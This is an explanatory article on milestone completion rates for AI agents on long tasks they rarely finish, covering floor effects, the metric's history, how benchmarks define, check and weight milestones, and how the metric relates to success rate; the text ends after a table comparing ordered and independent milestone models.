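# Milestone completion rate as a measure of AI agents on long tasks they rarely finish

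## What is a milestone completion rate, and why is it used?

A milestone completion rate is the average share of a task's intermediate goals that an AI agent reaches, whether or not it finishes the task. Researchers report it mainly for tasks so long that almost every attempt fails. On those tasks, the usual measure, the fraction of attempts that succeed, is at or near zero for most agents, so researchers learn little from it. Counting intermediate goals lets them measure partial progress.

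### Agents, runs and long-horizon tasks

An agent is a language model with access to tools that acts over many steps towards a goal. *AgentQuest* (Gioacchini, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which the agent must find a hidden four-digit code. After each guess, the game program returns how many digits are correct and in the right position, and how many are correct but in the wrong position. The agent uses this feedback to choose its next guess, and continues until it finds the code or runs out of steps. Each attempt at the task is called a run. The success rate is the fraction of runs that complete the whole task, so an agent that finds the code in 7 out of 15 games has a success rate of 47%.

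Long-horizon tasks need many dependent steps, often hundreds of actions or hours of human work. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, agents reproduce published experiments or repair broken scientific software from a command line, and a typical run takes around 200 turns and more than an hour.

The number of actions an agent takes doesn't determine whether a task is long. An agent that takes 50 actions on a simple job because it keeps failing at the same point is failing a short task, as *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) points out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also avoids defining long-horizon tasks by step count, since repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty operations. It defines them by whether the outcome depends on keeping track of earlier work, or on recovering from errors, across repeated interactions.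 Milestones divide up the task regardless of how many steps the agent takes, so an agent that wanders for 300 steps and reaches two of ten milestones has completed 20% of them.

Success rates near zero are still common, even though agents have improved quickly. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of task that leading models complete half the time. According to Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, that length rose from four seconds in 2019 to more than sixteen hours in 2026. Success rates remain low partly because benchmark designers aim for low scores. Li and colleagues repeatedly ran a current model on their draft tasks and adjusted the tasks until they were hard for it but still solvable in principle. Other designers have reason to do the same, because a benchmark that current models already pass can measure little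 further improvement.

### Milestones, and an example with five runs

A milestone is a checkable intermediate goal within a task. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists four for the household task "put a clean egg in the microwave": open the fridge, take out the egg, clean it in the sink, and put it in the microwave. An agent that opens the fridge and then gets stuck has reached a quarter of them. Other researchers call milestones "subgoals", "subtasks" or "checkpoints".

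Now take a task with ten milestones. They are ordered, meaning that an agent can reach them only in a fixed sequence and a failure at one blocks all the later ones. They are also equally weighted, so each counts for a tenth. The tenth milestone is the finished task. An agent makes five runs:

| Run | Milestones reached | Share of the ten | Task finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 90% | No |
| B | 7 | 70% | No |
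| C | 7 | 70% | No |
| D | 3 | 30% | No |
| E | 0 | 0% | No |

The success rate is 0 out of 5. The runs reached 26 milestones out of a possible 50, so the milestone completion rate is 52%.

*EgoHumanoid-V2* (2026) scores a humanoid robot on how many of three stages it completes when opening a refrigerator. The robot's hand must approach the gap beside the door, hook into the gap, and open the door. Scoring stops at the first failure, so each trial earns 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the task score is the average over 20 trials.

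An average like this may not describe any single run. Of the five runs above, one nearly finished, two got most of the way, one stalled early and one never got going. None stopped near the halfway mark, and the 52% combines four quite different kinds of failure. It isn't a probability either, though labels can make it look like one. *SiMDex* (2026), which tests robot hands, divides the total partial credit by the maximum and calls the result "Success Rate". By that convention, these five runs would have a success rate of 52%, even though all of them failed.

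### The floor effect

A test has a floor effect when everyone below a certain level gets the same lowest score. Most preschool children would score near the bottom of an IQ test for adults, so a psychologist would learn almost nothing about how they differ. Success rates have the same problem on long tasks, because agents that rarely finish score near zero even if some get much further than others.

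Suppose a second agent attempts the ten-milestone task and its five runs reach 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 milestones. Its success rate is zero, the same as the first agent's, but its milestone completion rate is only 2%. Now suppose the first agent is improved until its runs reach 9, 9, 8, 8 and 7 milestones. Its milestone completion rate rises from 52% to 82%, while its success rate stays at zero. If a benchmark reports only success, readers can't use it to rank the two agents or detect the improvement. It also gives the same score to run A, which failed at the last step, and run E, which never reached the first milestone.

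Of the 17 models that Li and colleagues tested on 46 tasks, ten completed none perfectly. Two of the ten, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, also completed none when the bar was lowered to 95% of the available credit. Yet Kimi K2.6 earned an average partial credit of 0.25, compared with 0.10 for Grok 4.20. Kimi K2.6 also had five near misses, which the benchmark defines as scores from 0.75 up to 0.95, and the best of them reached 0.94. It is hard to call the two models equal given these results. Smaller differences are less reliable. Among the models that solved exactly one task at the 95% bar, average credit ranged from 0.27 to 0.32, and with a single attempt per task, a gap of that size could well be chance.

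Milestones help only if agents can reach some of them. *BEHAVIOR* (2021), a benchmark of simulated household chores, adopted the fraction of goal conditions met as its main score because a yes-or-no result "cannot assess interim progress". But when its designers trained robots on the twelve simplest of its hundred activities, with realistic movement and camera input, the robots met no goal condition in any of them. A very low milestone rate can still be useful, because it shows that an agent was not close to finishing. The agent that Gioacchini and colleagues tested, for example, solved no Sudoku puzzles and made only 8% progress on them.

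A success rate and a partial-credit score together show whether an agent that never finishes a task can still do part of it. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), no run satisfies every condition on twelve of a hundred household tasks, but the robots earn some partial credit on ten of those twelve. When that credit is substantial, the remaining problem is to satisfy every condition in the same run, whereas a score close to zero means the robot cannot yet do the activity at all, which calls for quite different work from the developer. *Mind2Act World* (2026) reports both measures because a success rate doesn't show how far a failed run got, and a progress score on its own can reward work that never completes anything.

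The floor effect can also fade. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger successor benchmark on which the best model had completed 43% of the tasks perfectly by October 2026. At that level, the success rate alone can largely distinguish the leading models. The floor effect is therefore a reason to count milestones only for particular agents on a particular benchmark, while their success rates remain at or near zero.

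### Where the metric came from

Robotics used the idea well before language-model agents existed. RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots, began in 2006 with yes-or-no scoring. According to *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home* (Matamoros, Seib and Paulus, 2019), this made performance hard to analyse, and in 2008 the organisers split each test into a sequence of goals.

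Milestone scoring can rank agents even when none of them finishes the task, as it did in the 2019 MineRL competition. Teams trained agents to obtain a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which requires a chain of simpler items first, and an agent earned points the first time it obtained each item. The points doubled at each step, except that the diamond was worth four times the item before it. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that no team got a diamond. The top nine finalists still had scores ranging from 61.61 down to 7.87, and the winner's agent got as far as the last item before the diamond. By 2022 a model from OpenAI was obtaining diamonds in 20% of its runs, according to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023). That success is hard to read as a continuation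 of the 2019 progress, since the 2019 rules made every team train from scratch on a tight budget.

*ALFRED* (2019), which tested how well a simulated robot follows written household instructions, reported "goal-condition success" alongside task success. A robot told to put a hot slice of potato on the counter scores 50% if it slices the potato and puts a slice there without heating it, because it has met two of the four conditions. In unfamiliar rooms, the early systems met about 7% of conditions and finished at most 0.5% of tasks, while people finished 91%. The 7% was weak evidence of skill, because a version of the system with no camera input met 6.6%.

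The earlier benchmark most similar to the five-run example is *CALVIN* (2021). A robot arm receives five instructions in a row and gets each new one only after completing the previous one. The best early system completed the first instruction in 48.9% of sequences and all five in 0.08%. Adding the shares of sequences in which it completed at least one, two, three, four and five instructions gives an average of 0.65 instructions per sequence, or a milestone completion rate of 13%. Later work used that average as the main result, and it has since risen close to its maximum. *Long-horizon Compositional Manipulation via Meta-Network Dynamic Adaptation* (2026) reports 4.58 out of five in a room the robot had not trained in.

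Early arguments for measuring the partial progress of language-model agents date from 2024. Ma and colleagues introduced a "progress rate" because most models had success rates close to zero in difficult environments, which made them hard to tell apart. For example, two small models of the time, Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b, finished similar shares of tasks (2.1% and 3.9%), but their progress rates differed more clearly (18.9% and 24.6%).

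Gioacchini and colleagues, who used the term "milestones", had the more practical aim of helping developers find out why an agent fails. They also noted that when a task has only one milestone, the measure is the same as the success rate. In their Mastermind games, the agent made steady progress for about 22 steps, then stalled at roughly 55% and repeated guesses it had already made. After they changed the agent to deal with the repetition, it solved 9 of 15 games, up from 7. A gain of two games is weak evidence that the change helped, but they had located the fault from the progress curve without using the success rate.

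### Ranking, forecasting and claims of competence

Debugging of that kind is fairly uncontroversial, because a developer can check the diagnosis by fixing the agent. People also use milestone completion rates to draw conclusions that they cannot check as directly. Three of these uses need to be discussed separately because they rely on the rate in very different ways.

Ranking agents is the least demanding use of a milestone completion rate, since it requires only that the agent with the higher rate be better in the sense the reader cares about. Even that is not always true. Ma and colleagues found that CodeLlama-34b made more progress than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but finished fewer tasks (7.6% against 10.0%), partly because it often failed to issue the "finish" command when a job was done. They count this in favour of the progress rate, since one such quirk does not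 pull down the whole score, but someone who needed finished jobs would probably prefer the smaller model.

Estimating or forecasting success is a more demanding use of the milestone rate, because the rate stands in for something nobody has observed, either a present success rate too small to show up in a handful of runs or the success rate of a future model. Li and colleagues expect near misses to give "an important early signal of progress" before full passes appear. Whether Run A, with nine milestones out of ten, is such a signal depends on how hard the tenth milestone is, and the other nine may give no information about that.

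A claim of competence goes further still, because it infers what the agent can do from its completion rate. A rate of 52% does not by itself show that the agent can do half the job. For that, the milestones would have to be worth something to somebody when the task stays unfinished, or measure a skill that carries over to other work, and a count of milestones does not establish either. Ma and colleagues come close to making this claim when they write that the progress rate "reflects the overall ability of the agent at each step", as do Li and colleagues when they object that yes-or-no scoring "frequently labels hours of useful progress as total failure". Partial progress may not be useful. A robot that has hooked its hand into the refrigerator door has earned two thirds of the credit, but the food is still out of reach. A half-repaired program may save a day's work for the colleague who takes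 it over, unless that colleague has to spend the day finding out what the agent broke.

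## How are milestones chosen, checked and added up?

The credit an agent earns for a half-repaired program depends on choices the benchmark's designers made in advance. They decide who writes the milestones, what counts as evidence of reaching one, whether order matters, whether an agent can lose credit it has already earned, and how much each milestone weighs. These choices vary so widely that the same run can score anywhere from 0 to 1.

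### Who writes the milestones

Some designers rely on working professionals. For *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), more than 250 industry experts submitted projects they had completed, each with the expected result and a grading specification. Engineers turned each specification into code, and a committee of experts then checked that the grading was neither too strict nor too lenient. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), which covers law, consulting and investment banking, experts wrote short statements that a grader can mark true or false. They also wrote an ideal answer to each task and graded it by hand, which reveals any statement that a correct answer would fail.

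Statements like these are milestones only in a loose sense, because they describe parts of a finished product, such as a correct figure in a report, rather than stages on the way to it. A score based on them measures how much of the product is right, which is not quite the same as how far the agent got. An agent that did hours of sound analysis but never saved a file would score zero.

Writing milestones by hand takes a long time. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, present KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which an agent researches a subject on the live web and turns the findings into a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. They report that each task took 9 to 18 hours of expert work, including writing the grading program. A language model drafted each program, but the draft "always contains mistakes or misses steps", so a person corrected it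 until it gave full marks to an ideal document made by hand.

Existing software can supply milestones too. *SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is built from 30 open-source business applications. For each application, annotators helped by a coding agent wrote a requirements document, averaging more than 4,000 lines, and turned the requirements they could verify into checks. The agent under test has to build the application from that document. Ren and colleagues could run the original application through the checks and revise any task it didn't pass. That shows the milestones can all be reached together, but not whether the checks are fair to an agent that builds a sound application in a different way. To reduce the risk of unfairness, they also give the agent a list of details that the requirements leave ambiguous, such as the default rules for splitting results into pages.

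Language models can also write the milestones, which then need to be checked for quality. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) generates its tasks and grading criteria automatically, and two experts who reviewed a sample gave average ratings of 4.46 and 4.53. Their paired ratings differed by at most one point in 95.9% of cases, but such agreement is easy to reach when both reviewers give high marks to nearly everything. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, has reviewers apply its generated criteria to pieces of work of known, different quality to see whether the criteria identify the flaws in the weaker ones. Two evaluators also score the same piece independently, to find wording that people or models read differently. These checks are closer to what a milestone count needs because they test the criteria by scoring actual work, although the reviewers may themselves be language models.

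A few tasks have built-in milestones. Gioacchini and colleagues treat each digit of the Mastermind code as a milestone, so a guess of 2318 against the code 5618 has two of four digits in place and a progress of 0.5. Most tasks have no such natural unit, so researchers have to write the milestones themselves, and they can disagree about how to divide up tasks even in the same environment. Ma and colleagues discarded the subgoals that came with ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulation, because they found them sparse and unevenly weighted, and wrote their own. An agent's measured progress in ScienceWorld therefore depends on which set of subgoals the researcher uses.

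### How to check that an agent reached one

The most reproducible check is a program that inspects what the agent left behind. Li and colleagues run theirs at the end of the run, inside the isolated computer environment where the agent worked. Some of their checks are yes-or-no, such as whether all of a program's tests pass. Others return a fraction, so a milestone can be partly reached. If the task is to reproduce a published measurement, the agent earns 1 for a value within tolerance, and the credit falls linearly to 0 as the error grows. Li and colleagues give most of the credit for hidden tests with harder inputs, so that an agent can't score well by tailoring its program to the few examples it can see.

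*The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses short programs in the same way. Its agents work in a simulated software company, and one task has milestones for copying a code repository, building the program and launching a server that responds to requests. Some of the checking programs read the record of the agent's actions instead of the final state, for instance to confirm that the agent opened a particular web page.

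Ma and colleagues use a simpler method, matching text. They assign a text pattern to each subgoal and search for it in the description of the agent's current situation. This works well in simulated worlds, where the program describes the same event in the same words every time, but would work badly on a free-form report. They compared the resulting progress rates with human judgements of 60 runs per task.

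Designers use a language model to judge slides, videos and other products that a program can't easily assess, but they generally try to limit its discretion. Sun and colleagues reject any task whose only proposed grading method is to ask a model whether the result looks correct. Where they can't avoid a model, they ask it narrow yes-or-no questions tied to specific evidence, and ordinary code adds up the answers. In *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a personal computer, the judge likewise receives one criterion at a time and is told to ignore all other requirements.

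Judges of this kind still make mistakes. Gill and colleagues had an expert assess 100 individual checks in KNOWS, and the expert agreed with the automatic verdict on 82% of them. Agreement was 89% on a separate set of 100 checks that relied on a model.

Errors like these affect the success rate far more than the milestone rate. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of correct items at random, a flawless piece of work will still earn 98% of the credit on average. But if the task has 25 items, about the average in KNOWS, the chance that flawless work passes all of them is 0.98 to the 25th power, or about 60%, so the grader will record about two in five flawless pieces of work as failures. Grading error may therefore explain some of the gap between a benchmark's partial scores and its success rate, and it can explain more of the gap when tasks have more items. Testing each grader on a correct example,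 as Gill and colleagues do, helps, but an agent's correct work may look quite different from the example.

### Order, and credit that an agent can lose

The simplest way to count milestones is to add up the ones the agent reached, in any order. OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks, does this. Its grading checks an average of 27 conditions in the final state and accepts any path to them, according to *Milestone-Based Evaluation and Training for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026), an overview by Snorkel AI, which sells training data.

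Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, count in order. Each of the 82 engineering tasks in their benchmark, MettleBench, has a fixed list of acceptance criteria, and an agent gets credit only up to the first one it fails:

ρ = ℓ / n

Here n is the number of criteria in the list, and ℓ is how many the final state satisfies, counting from the top and stopping at the first failure. An agent that satisfies nine of ten criteria but fails the third has ℓ = 2 and a score of 0.2.

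This strict rule suits the test because the list is hidden from the agent. Each time the agent submits its work, it learns only about the first criterion it fails, so it has to work down from the top, and its place in the list is a reasonable measure of its progress. If the agent could see all ten criteria from the start, it might meet later ones before earlier ones, and the same rule would not count that work.

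Ren and colleagues take a position between these two. They link their 5,370 checks with 6,167 dependencies, so if an application's login doesn't work, the grader skips the checks that need a logged-in user. They explain that this stops a basic error from being "repeatedly penalized" in later checks. It helps with diagnosis, since a developer can tell a skipped check from a failed one, but it may not protect the score. A task's score is the points earned divided by the maximum for the task, and a skipped check earns no points. As the rule is written, an agent can still lose the points for every check that depends on one early failure.

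Designers must also decide what happens when an agent reaches a milestone and later undoes it. Ma and colleagues let the agent keep its best result. Their progress rate after step t is

rₜ = the largest value, over all steps i from 0 to t, of (1/K) × Σₖ f(sᵢ, gₖ)

where K is the number of subgoals, gₖ is the k-th subgoal, sᵢ is the state of the environment after step i, and f is 1 if that state matches the subgoal and 0 if it doesn't. The sum counts the subgoals matched at step i, dividing by K turns the count into a fraction, and taking the largest value means that progress can rise but never fall. For tasks in which a program can measure how close the current state is to the goal, such as filling in a spreadsheet, they use that closeness directly in place of the count, again keeping the highest value so far.

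The formula measures progress as the highest share of milestones met at any one moment, not the total met over the whole run. If an agent meets the first of two milestones, then undoes it while meeting the second, its progress is one half, because the two never held at the same time.

In other designs, an agent can lose credit it has already earned. Gioacchini and colleagues allow progress to go down during a run, as it does in Mastermind when a new guess has fewer digits in place than the last. Li and colleagues, and Zhuang and colleagues, check only the final state, so anything the agent has broken by then earns nothing. *MyPCBench* explicitly instructs its judge to fail a criterion if a later step undid it. The loss can be large in MettleBench, which counts only the criteria satisfied before the first unsatisfied one. An agent that has satisfied the first seven of ten criteria and breaks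 the second while working on the eighth drops from 0.7 to 0.1.

An agent's best moment and its final state are both worth knowing. Suppose an agent repairs eight of a program's ten parts, then deletes a configuration file and disables five of the eight. It scores 0.8 at its best moment, which is evidence of what it can do, and 0.3 in its final state, which is what the user gets. Readers of a results table can easily overlook which score is reported. *MOST* (2026), which tests household robots on chores lasting several minutes, reports "average maximum task progress", which a reader who misses the word "maximum" could mistake for progress at the end of the run.

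### Weights, bonuses and gates

Once each milestone has a score, something has to combine them. Li and colleagues use a weighted mean:

R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

R is the score for the task, rₖ is the score on milestone k, from 0 to 1, and wₖ is the weight of that milestone. Both sums run over all the task's milestones. The weights are equal by default, which makes R the average milestone score. On some tasks, the designers give the final goal more weight.

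Xu and colleagues assign points to each milestone according to how much it matters to completing the task. In *LifeSearch* (2026), which grades research reports on everyday and professional questions, annotators weight each criterion by its importance to the user's request. An important milestone isn't necessarily difficult, so a score weighted by importance doesn't measure how much of a task's difficulty the agent has overcome.

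Xu and colleagues also hold back half of the credit for finishing:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F

The score for each task is half the fraction of milestone points earned plus half of F, which is 1 if the agent passed every milestone and 0 otherwise. An unfinished run therefore always scores below 0.5, and passing the last milestone raises the score to 1. This rewards progress while keeping a strong incentive to finish. Averaged over all tasks, the score is half the milestone rate plus half the success rate, so readers can recover the milestone rate by doubling the score and subtracting the success rate. The best agent in the study finished 30.3% of tasks and scored 39.3%. Twice 39.3 minus 30.3 is 48.3, so it earned about 48% of the available points, well above its published score.

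A gate is a condition that the agent must meet before anything else counts. Most often, Sun and colleagues score a task as

score = G × q

where G is 1 if the result meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't, and q is a measure of quality between 0 and 1. In one family of tasks the agent writes instructions for a cutting machine. If the tool would collide with something, the score is 0, however accurate the surface would have been. Gates deal with one worry about partial credit, that an agent can collect it for something nobody could use. The price is that they bring back the floor effect. An agent whose cutting paths are excellent apart from a single collision gets the same score as one that wrote nothing.

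In the strictest form of this approach, a task passes only if all its criteria do. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, applies this rule to its judge-graded tasks, including their criteria about avoiding harmful steps. Across 77 of the tasks, 87 criteria check that the answer names the files the agent used, so an otherwise correct answer can fail for leaving out a file name.

A pass threshold is less strict than requiring a perfect score. Li and colleagues count a task as solved if R is at least 0.95. By that standard, the best model they tested, Grok 4.5, solved 13 of 46 tasks, nine of them with a perfect score. The number of milestones affects how strict the threshold is. If a task has twenty equally weighted yes-or-no milestones, an agent can miss one and still pass, but if it has ten, a single miss lowers R to 0.9 and the agent fails.

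The most lenient rule comes from Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, a test of whether web agents follow company policies as they work. Their "Partial Completion Rate" is

PCR = (1/T) × Σ aₜ

where T is the number of tasks and aₜ is 1 if at least one of the checks for task t succeeds. An agent that passes one check out of ten gets the same credit as an agent that passes all ten. The rate can never be lower than the plain milestone rate, and it is usually higher. It measures how often an agent gets anywhere at all. Levy and colleagues also report a version with a gate, which gives credit only if the agent broke none of the policies that applied to the task.

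Gill and colleagues avoid having to pick one rule by reporting four. Each KNOWS task has several milestones, and each milestone consists of several checks. Let C be the number of milestones, nⱼ the number of checks in milestone j, and kⱼ the number of those that the agent passes. Their measures for a task are:

- Success rate: 1 if the agent passes every check, otherwise 0.
- Average Successful Checkpoints: the share of the C milestones for which kⱼ = nⱼ, meaning that the agent passed every check in the milestone.
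- Average Checkpoint Fraction: (1/C) × Σ kⱼ/nⱼ, the average share of checks passed within a milestone.
- Step Fraction: Σ kⱼ / Σ nⱼ, the share of all checks passed, regardless of milestone.

One task asks for a slide deck on the history of video games. It has four milestones: the title slide (6 checks), the content slides (8), the summary slide (4) and the images (4). Suppose two agents each fail three of the 22 checks. One fails a single check in each of the last three milestones, and the other fails three checks on the images.

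| Measure | Failures spread over three milestones | All failures in the images |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0 | 0 |
| Average Successful Checkpoints | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Average Checkpoint Fraction | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Step Fraction | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The strictest of the partial measures scores the second agent three times as high as the first, while the other two score them about the same. Both results are defensible because the second agent has three parts of the deck ready to use and the first has only the title slide, but each of the first agent's other parts may need just a minute's correction. The measures also differ widely in the actual results. The best agent, Perplexity's Comet browser, scored 2.7%, 35.4%, 70.0% and 64.7% on the four measures, in the order listed, for the same set of runs.

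### The same run under different rules

Run A in the earlier example reached the first nine of ten milestones. The table shows its score under each rule, alongside the score of a run that misses only the third milestone on a task where the agent can reach them in any order. The milestones are yes-or-no and count equally unless the rule changes their weights.

| Scoring rule | Misses only the tenth | Misses only the third |
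|---|---|---|
| Plain fraction | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Half the credit held back for finishing | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Half the weight on the tenth milestone | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Credit only up to the first failure | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Third milestone as a gate, the other nine as quality | 0.89 | 0 |
| Pass threshold of 0.95 on the plain fraction | 0 | 0 |
| Any check passes | 1 | 1 |

The agent's behaviour is the same in every row. Averages over several runs vary just as much with the scoring rule. The five runs in the earlier example, which have a plain milestone rate of 52%, would score 26% if half the credit were reserved for finishing, 29% if the last milestone carried half the weight, and 80% under the any-check rule, because four of the five passed at least one check.

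Different scoring rules can rank the same agents differently, so a reader can't always convert a score under one rule into a score under another. For example, one agent might finish half of its runs and reach no milestones in the rest, while another reaches seven of ten milestones in every run but never finishes. The second agent leads 70% to 50% when the score is the plain fraction of milestones reached, but trails 35% to 50% when half the credit is reserved for finishing.

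The names of the measures do not show which scoring rule is in use. Researchers normally use "pass@1" for the share of tasks that an agent solves on the first attempt. Ren and colleagues report a "Pass@1" of 20.68% for their best agent, but by their own definition this figure is the average share of points earned per task, not the share of applications that the agent delivered in working order.

### How finely to divide a task

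Two benchmarks with the same scoring rule can be impossible to compare because their designers divide tasks differently. *APEX-Agents* has about four criteria per task. WindowsWorld, another benchmark that Snorkel AI describes, has about five subgoals, *LifeSearch* about 20 criteria, and *SaaSBench* an average of 179 checks. Milestones also vary in size. In many of the investment banking tasks in *APEX-Agents*, the answer is one number, such as a company's updated earnings, so one criterion may cover a long chain of calculations, while in another benchmark a milestone may be a single click.

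How milestones are divided matters because an agent's score rises whenever somebody splits a milestone that it already reaches. In the earlier task of putting a clean egg in the microwave, an agent that only opens the fridge scores 1 out of 4, or 25%. If "walk to the fridge" and "open the fridge door" replace "open the fridge", the same actions score 2 out of 5, or 40%. If four milestones replace the original one, they score 4 out of 7, or 57%.

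The effect is general. If an agent reaches m of n equally weighted milestones and a designer splits one of those it reached into two, the score changes from m/n to (m + 1)/(n + 1). The increase is

(n − m) / (n × (n + 1))

which is positive for every agent that hasn't reached all of the milestones. Splitting a milestone that the agent misses has the opposite effect, and would take the robot with the egg from 25% down to 20%. A designer who describes the easy opening of a task in detail and its difficult end in a single line will therefore get high milestone rates, without having intended anything of the kind.

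Under this formula, the increase is largest for the agents that have reached the fewest milestones. Suppose one agent reaches two of ten milestones and another reaches eight, and a designer splits a milestone that both reach into two. Their scores rise to 27% and 82%, and the difference shrinks from 60 percentage points to about 55. The ranking stays the same, but the size of the lead depends partly on how the designer wrote the list.

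Weights can remove part of the problem. If a milestone is split and the new ones share its weight, an agent that reaches all of them, or none, keeps its score. Averaging within each milestone first, as Gill and colleagues do in their Average Checkpoint Fraction, has the same effect, since a milestone counts once however many checks it contains. Someone still has to choose the original milestones and their weights, and there is no common unit for making those choices consistently across a slide deck, a cutting path and an egg. A milestone rate of 60% on one benchmark and 40% on another is therefore no evidence that the first agent is better or that the second benchmark is harder. Comparisons are more reliable when the agents attempt the same tasks with the same milestones, checks and scoring rule.

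## What does a milestone completion rate imply about the success rate?

Even when the tasks, milestones and scoring rule are fixed, a milestone completion rate only loosely constrains the success rate. An agent that reaches 52% of the milestones on a set of ten-milestone tasks might finish about half of its runs, or none of them. Simple arithmetic gives the limits of that range, but a more precise estimate requires assumptions about how the milestones depend on each other, and the most common assumption is badly wrong.

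### The range of possible success rates

Let M be the milestone completion rate, S the success rate and K the number of milestones in each task. Suppose each milestone is either reached or not, all milestones have equal weight, and a run succeeds only if it reaches all K.

The success rate S can't be higher than the milestone completion rate M. Each successful run scores 1, so the successful runs alone bring the average score up to S, and the failed runs can only add to it. The two rates are equal only if the agent reached no milestones in any failed run.

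There is also a lower limit. A failed run misses at least one milestone, so it loses at least 1/K of the credit. Failed runs make up 1 − S of the total, which means that the average loss, 1 − M, is at least (1 − S)/K. Rearranging gives

S ≥ 1 − K(1 − M)

With ten milestones, a milestone rate of 95% guarantees a success rate of at least 50%. At a milestone rate of 90%, the success rate could be zero, because every run could have reached nine milestones and stopped. In general, with K milestones, the milestone rate can be as high as 1 − 1/K without a single success. This limit rises as the designer divides the task more finely, from 80% for five milestones to 90% for ten and 96% for 27.

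The five runs in the earlier example had a milestone rate of 52% and no successes. Five runs that reached 10, 10, 6, 0 and 0 of the ten milestones would have the same milestone rate and a success rate of 40%.

Some measured success rates are close to the upper limit. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, each divided into three to six weighted subtasks. On tasks that would take a person two hours or more, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, earned 7% of the credit and finished 6% of its runs, so its failed runs added only about one percentage point of credit.

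The lower limit needs adjusting for many published scores. If milestones have different weights, a failed run may have missed only the lightest one, so that milestone's share of the credit takes the place of 1/K. If tasks have different numbers of milestones, using the largest K gives a limit that holds for the whole benchmark. If a single milestone can earn partial credit, there is no lower limit, because a run can fail by an arbitrarily small amount. These adjustments matter little in practice, because agents on long tasks rarely come near the completion rates at which the lower limit rises above zero.

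Researchers can use the same kind of reasoning whenever they have two averages but not the individual runs. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 43.6% of the tasks and satisfied every item on the instruction checklist in 19.0%. Even if it completed every task where it satisfied the whole checklist, it must have completed at least 24.6% of the tasks without doing so. The true figure could be as high as 43.6%, and researchers would need the individual runs to calculate it.

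### How far the failed runs got

A milestone rate combines two quantities that are worth separating. Since every successful run scores 1,

M = S + (1 − S) × F

where F is the average progress of the failed runs. Anyone who knows M and S can work out F, which is (M − S)/(1 − S). The formula holds for any weights, as long as success means full credit.

F, the average milestone completion rate among unfinished runs, is 52% for the five earlier runs that reached 9, 7, 7, 3 and 0 milestones. It is 20% for the runs that reached 10, 10, 6, 0 and 0. The first agent usually makes some progress but never finishes, while the second finished twice and reached no milestones in two of its other three runs. A developer would look for quite different faults in the two agents, even though M, the average over all runs, is 52% for both.

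Real benchmarks differ in this way too. In *FACET* (2026), which generates command-line tasks for training agents, runs passed 89.4% of the checks, but only 20.9% of runs passed them all. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of healthcare office work, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 89.7% of subtasks in one setting and 51.9% of whole tasks. The partial rates are almost identical, but the success rate in *HealthAdminBench* is about two and a half times as high. If all runs in a benchmark had the same number of checks, the failed runs would have passed an average of about 87% of their checks in *FACET* and 79% in *HealthAdminBench*.

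Failed runs can also complete few or no milestones. *DevicesWorld* (2026) tests agents on tasks that span several devices, and only about 28.7% of its failed runs met even one scored condition. The rest scored zero, so F, the average completion rate of failed runs, must be below 28.7%.

F is the better measure of how close an agent comes to finishing when it fails, but it can fall when the agent improves. Suppose three runs reach 10, 9 and 1 of ten milestones. The two failed runs average 50%, so F is 50%. If the developer fixes whatever stopped the second run, the runs reach 10, 10 and 1, and F drops to 10% because only the third run still counts as a failure.

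This effect complicates comparisons between agents. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 earned 49.5% of the credit and finished 13.0% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 earned 48.9% and finished 18.2%. GPT-5.5's failed runs averaged 42% of the credit, against 38% for Opus 4.7. That might mean that GPT-5.5 gets further on tasks it can't finish, but it might equally mean that its failures include some fairly easy tasks that Opus 4.7 completed. Comparing F only on tasks that both agents failed would remove most of this ambiguity.

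### Ordered milestones and independent milestones

Calculating a specific value of S from M requires an assumption about how a run proceeds. Two simple models, both with 30 milestones, give an idea of how much the assumption matters.

In the first model, the milestones are ordered, and an agent that has reached one milestone reaches the next with probability q, the conditional pass rate. It reaches the first milestone with probability q, the second with probability q², and the j-th with probability qʲ. Success means reaching the last one, so

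S = q^K

The average number of milestones reached is the sum of these probabilities, and dividing by K gives

M = (1/K) × (q + q² + … + q^K)

In the second model, the agent can reach the milestones in any order, and it passes each with probability p, independently of the others. M is then p, and S is p^K.

| Model with 30 milestones | Pass rate | S | M | Average progress of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
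| Ordered | 90% | 4.2% | 28.7% | 25.6% |
| Ordered | 95% | 21.5% | 49.7% | 36.0% |
| Any order, independent | 90% | 4.2% | 90.0% | 89.6% |
| Any order, independent | 95% | 21.5% | 95.0% | 93.6% |

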